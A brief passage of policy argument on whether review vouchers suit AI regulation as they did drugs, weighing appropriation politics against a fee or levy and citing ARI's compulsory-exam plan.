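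The main remaining argument for vouchers is political, since they need no appropriation. That argument was strong for drugs because the FDA's compulsory review already existed. For AI, Congress would first have to create a compulsory review, which would be much harder than adding a fee or levy to the same bill. ARI's plan for a compulsory system already has developers paying for private examinations.
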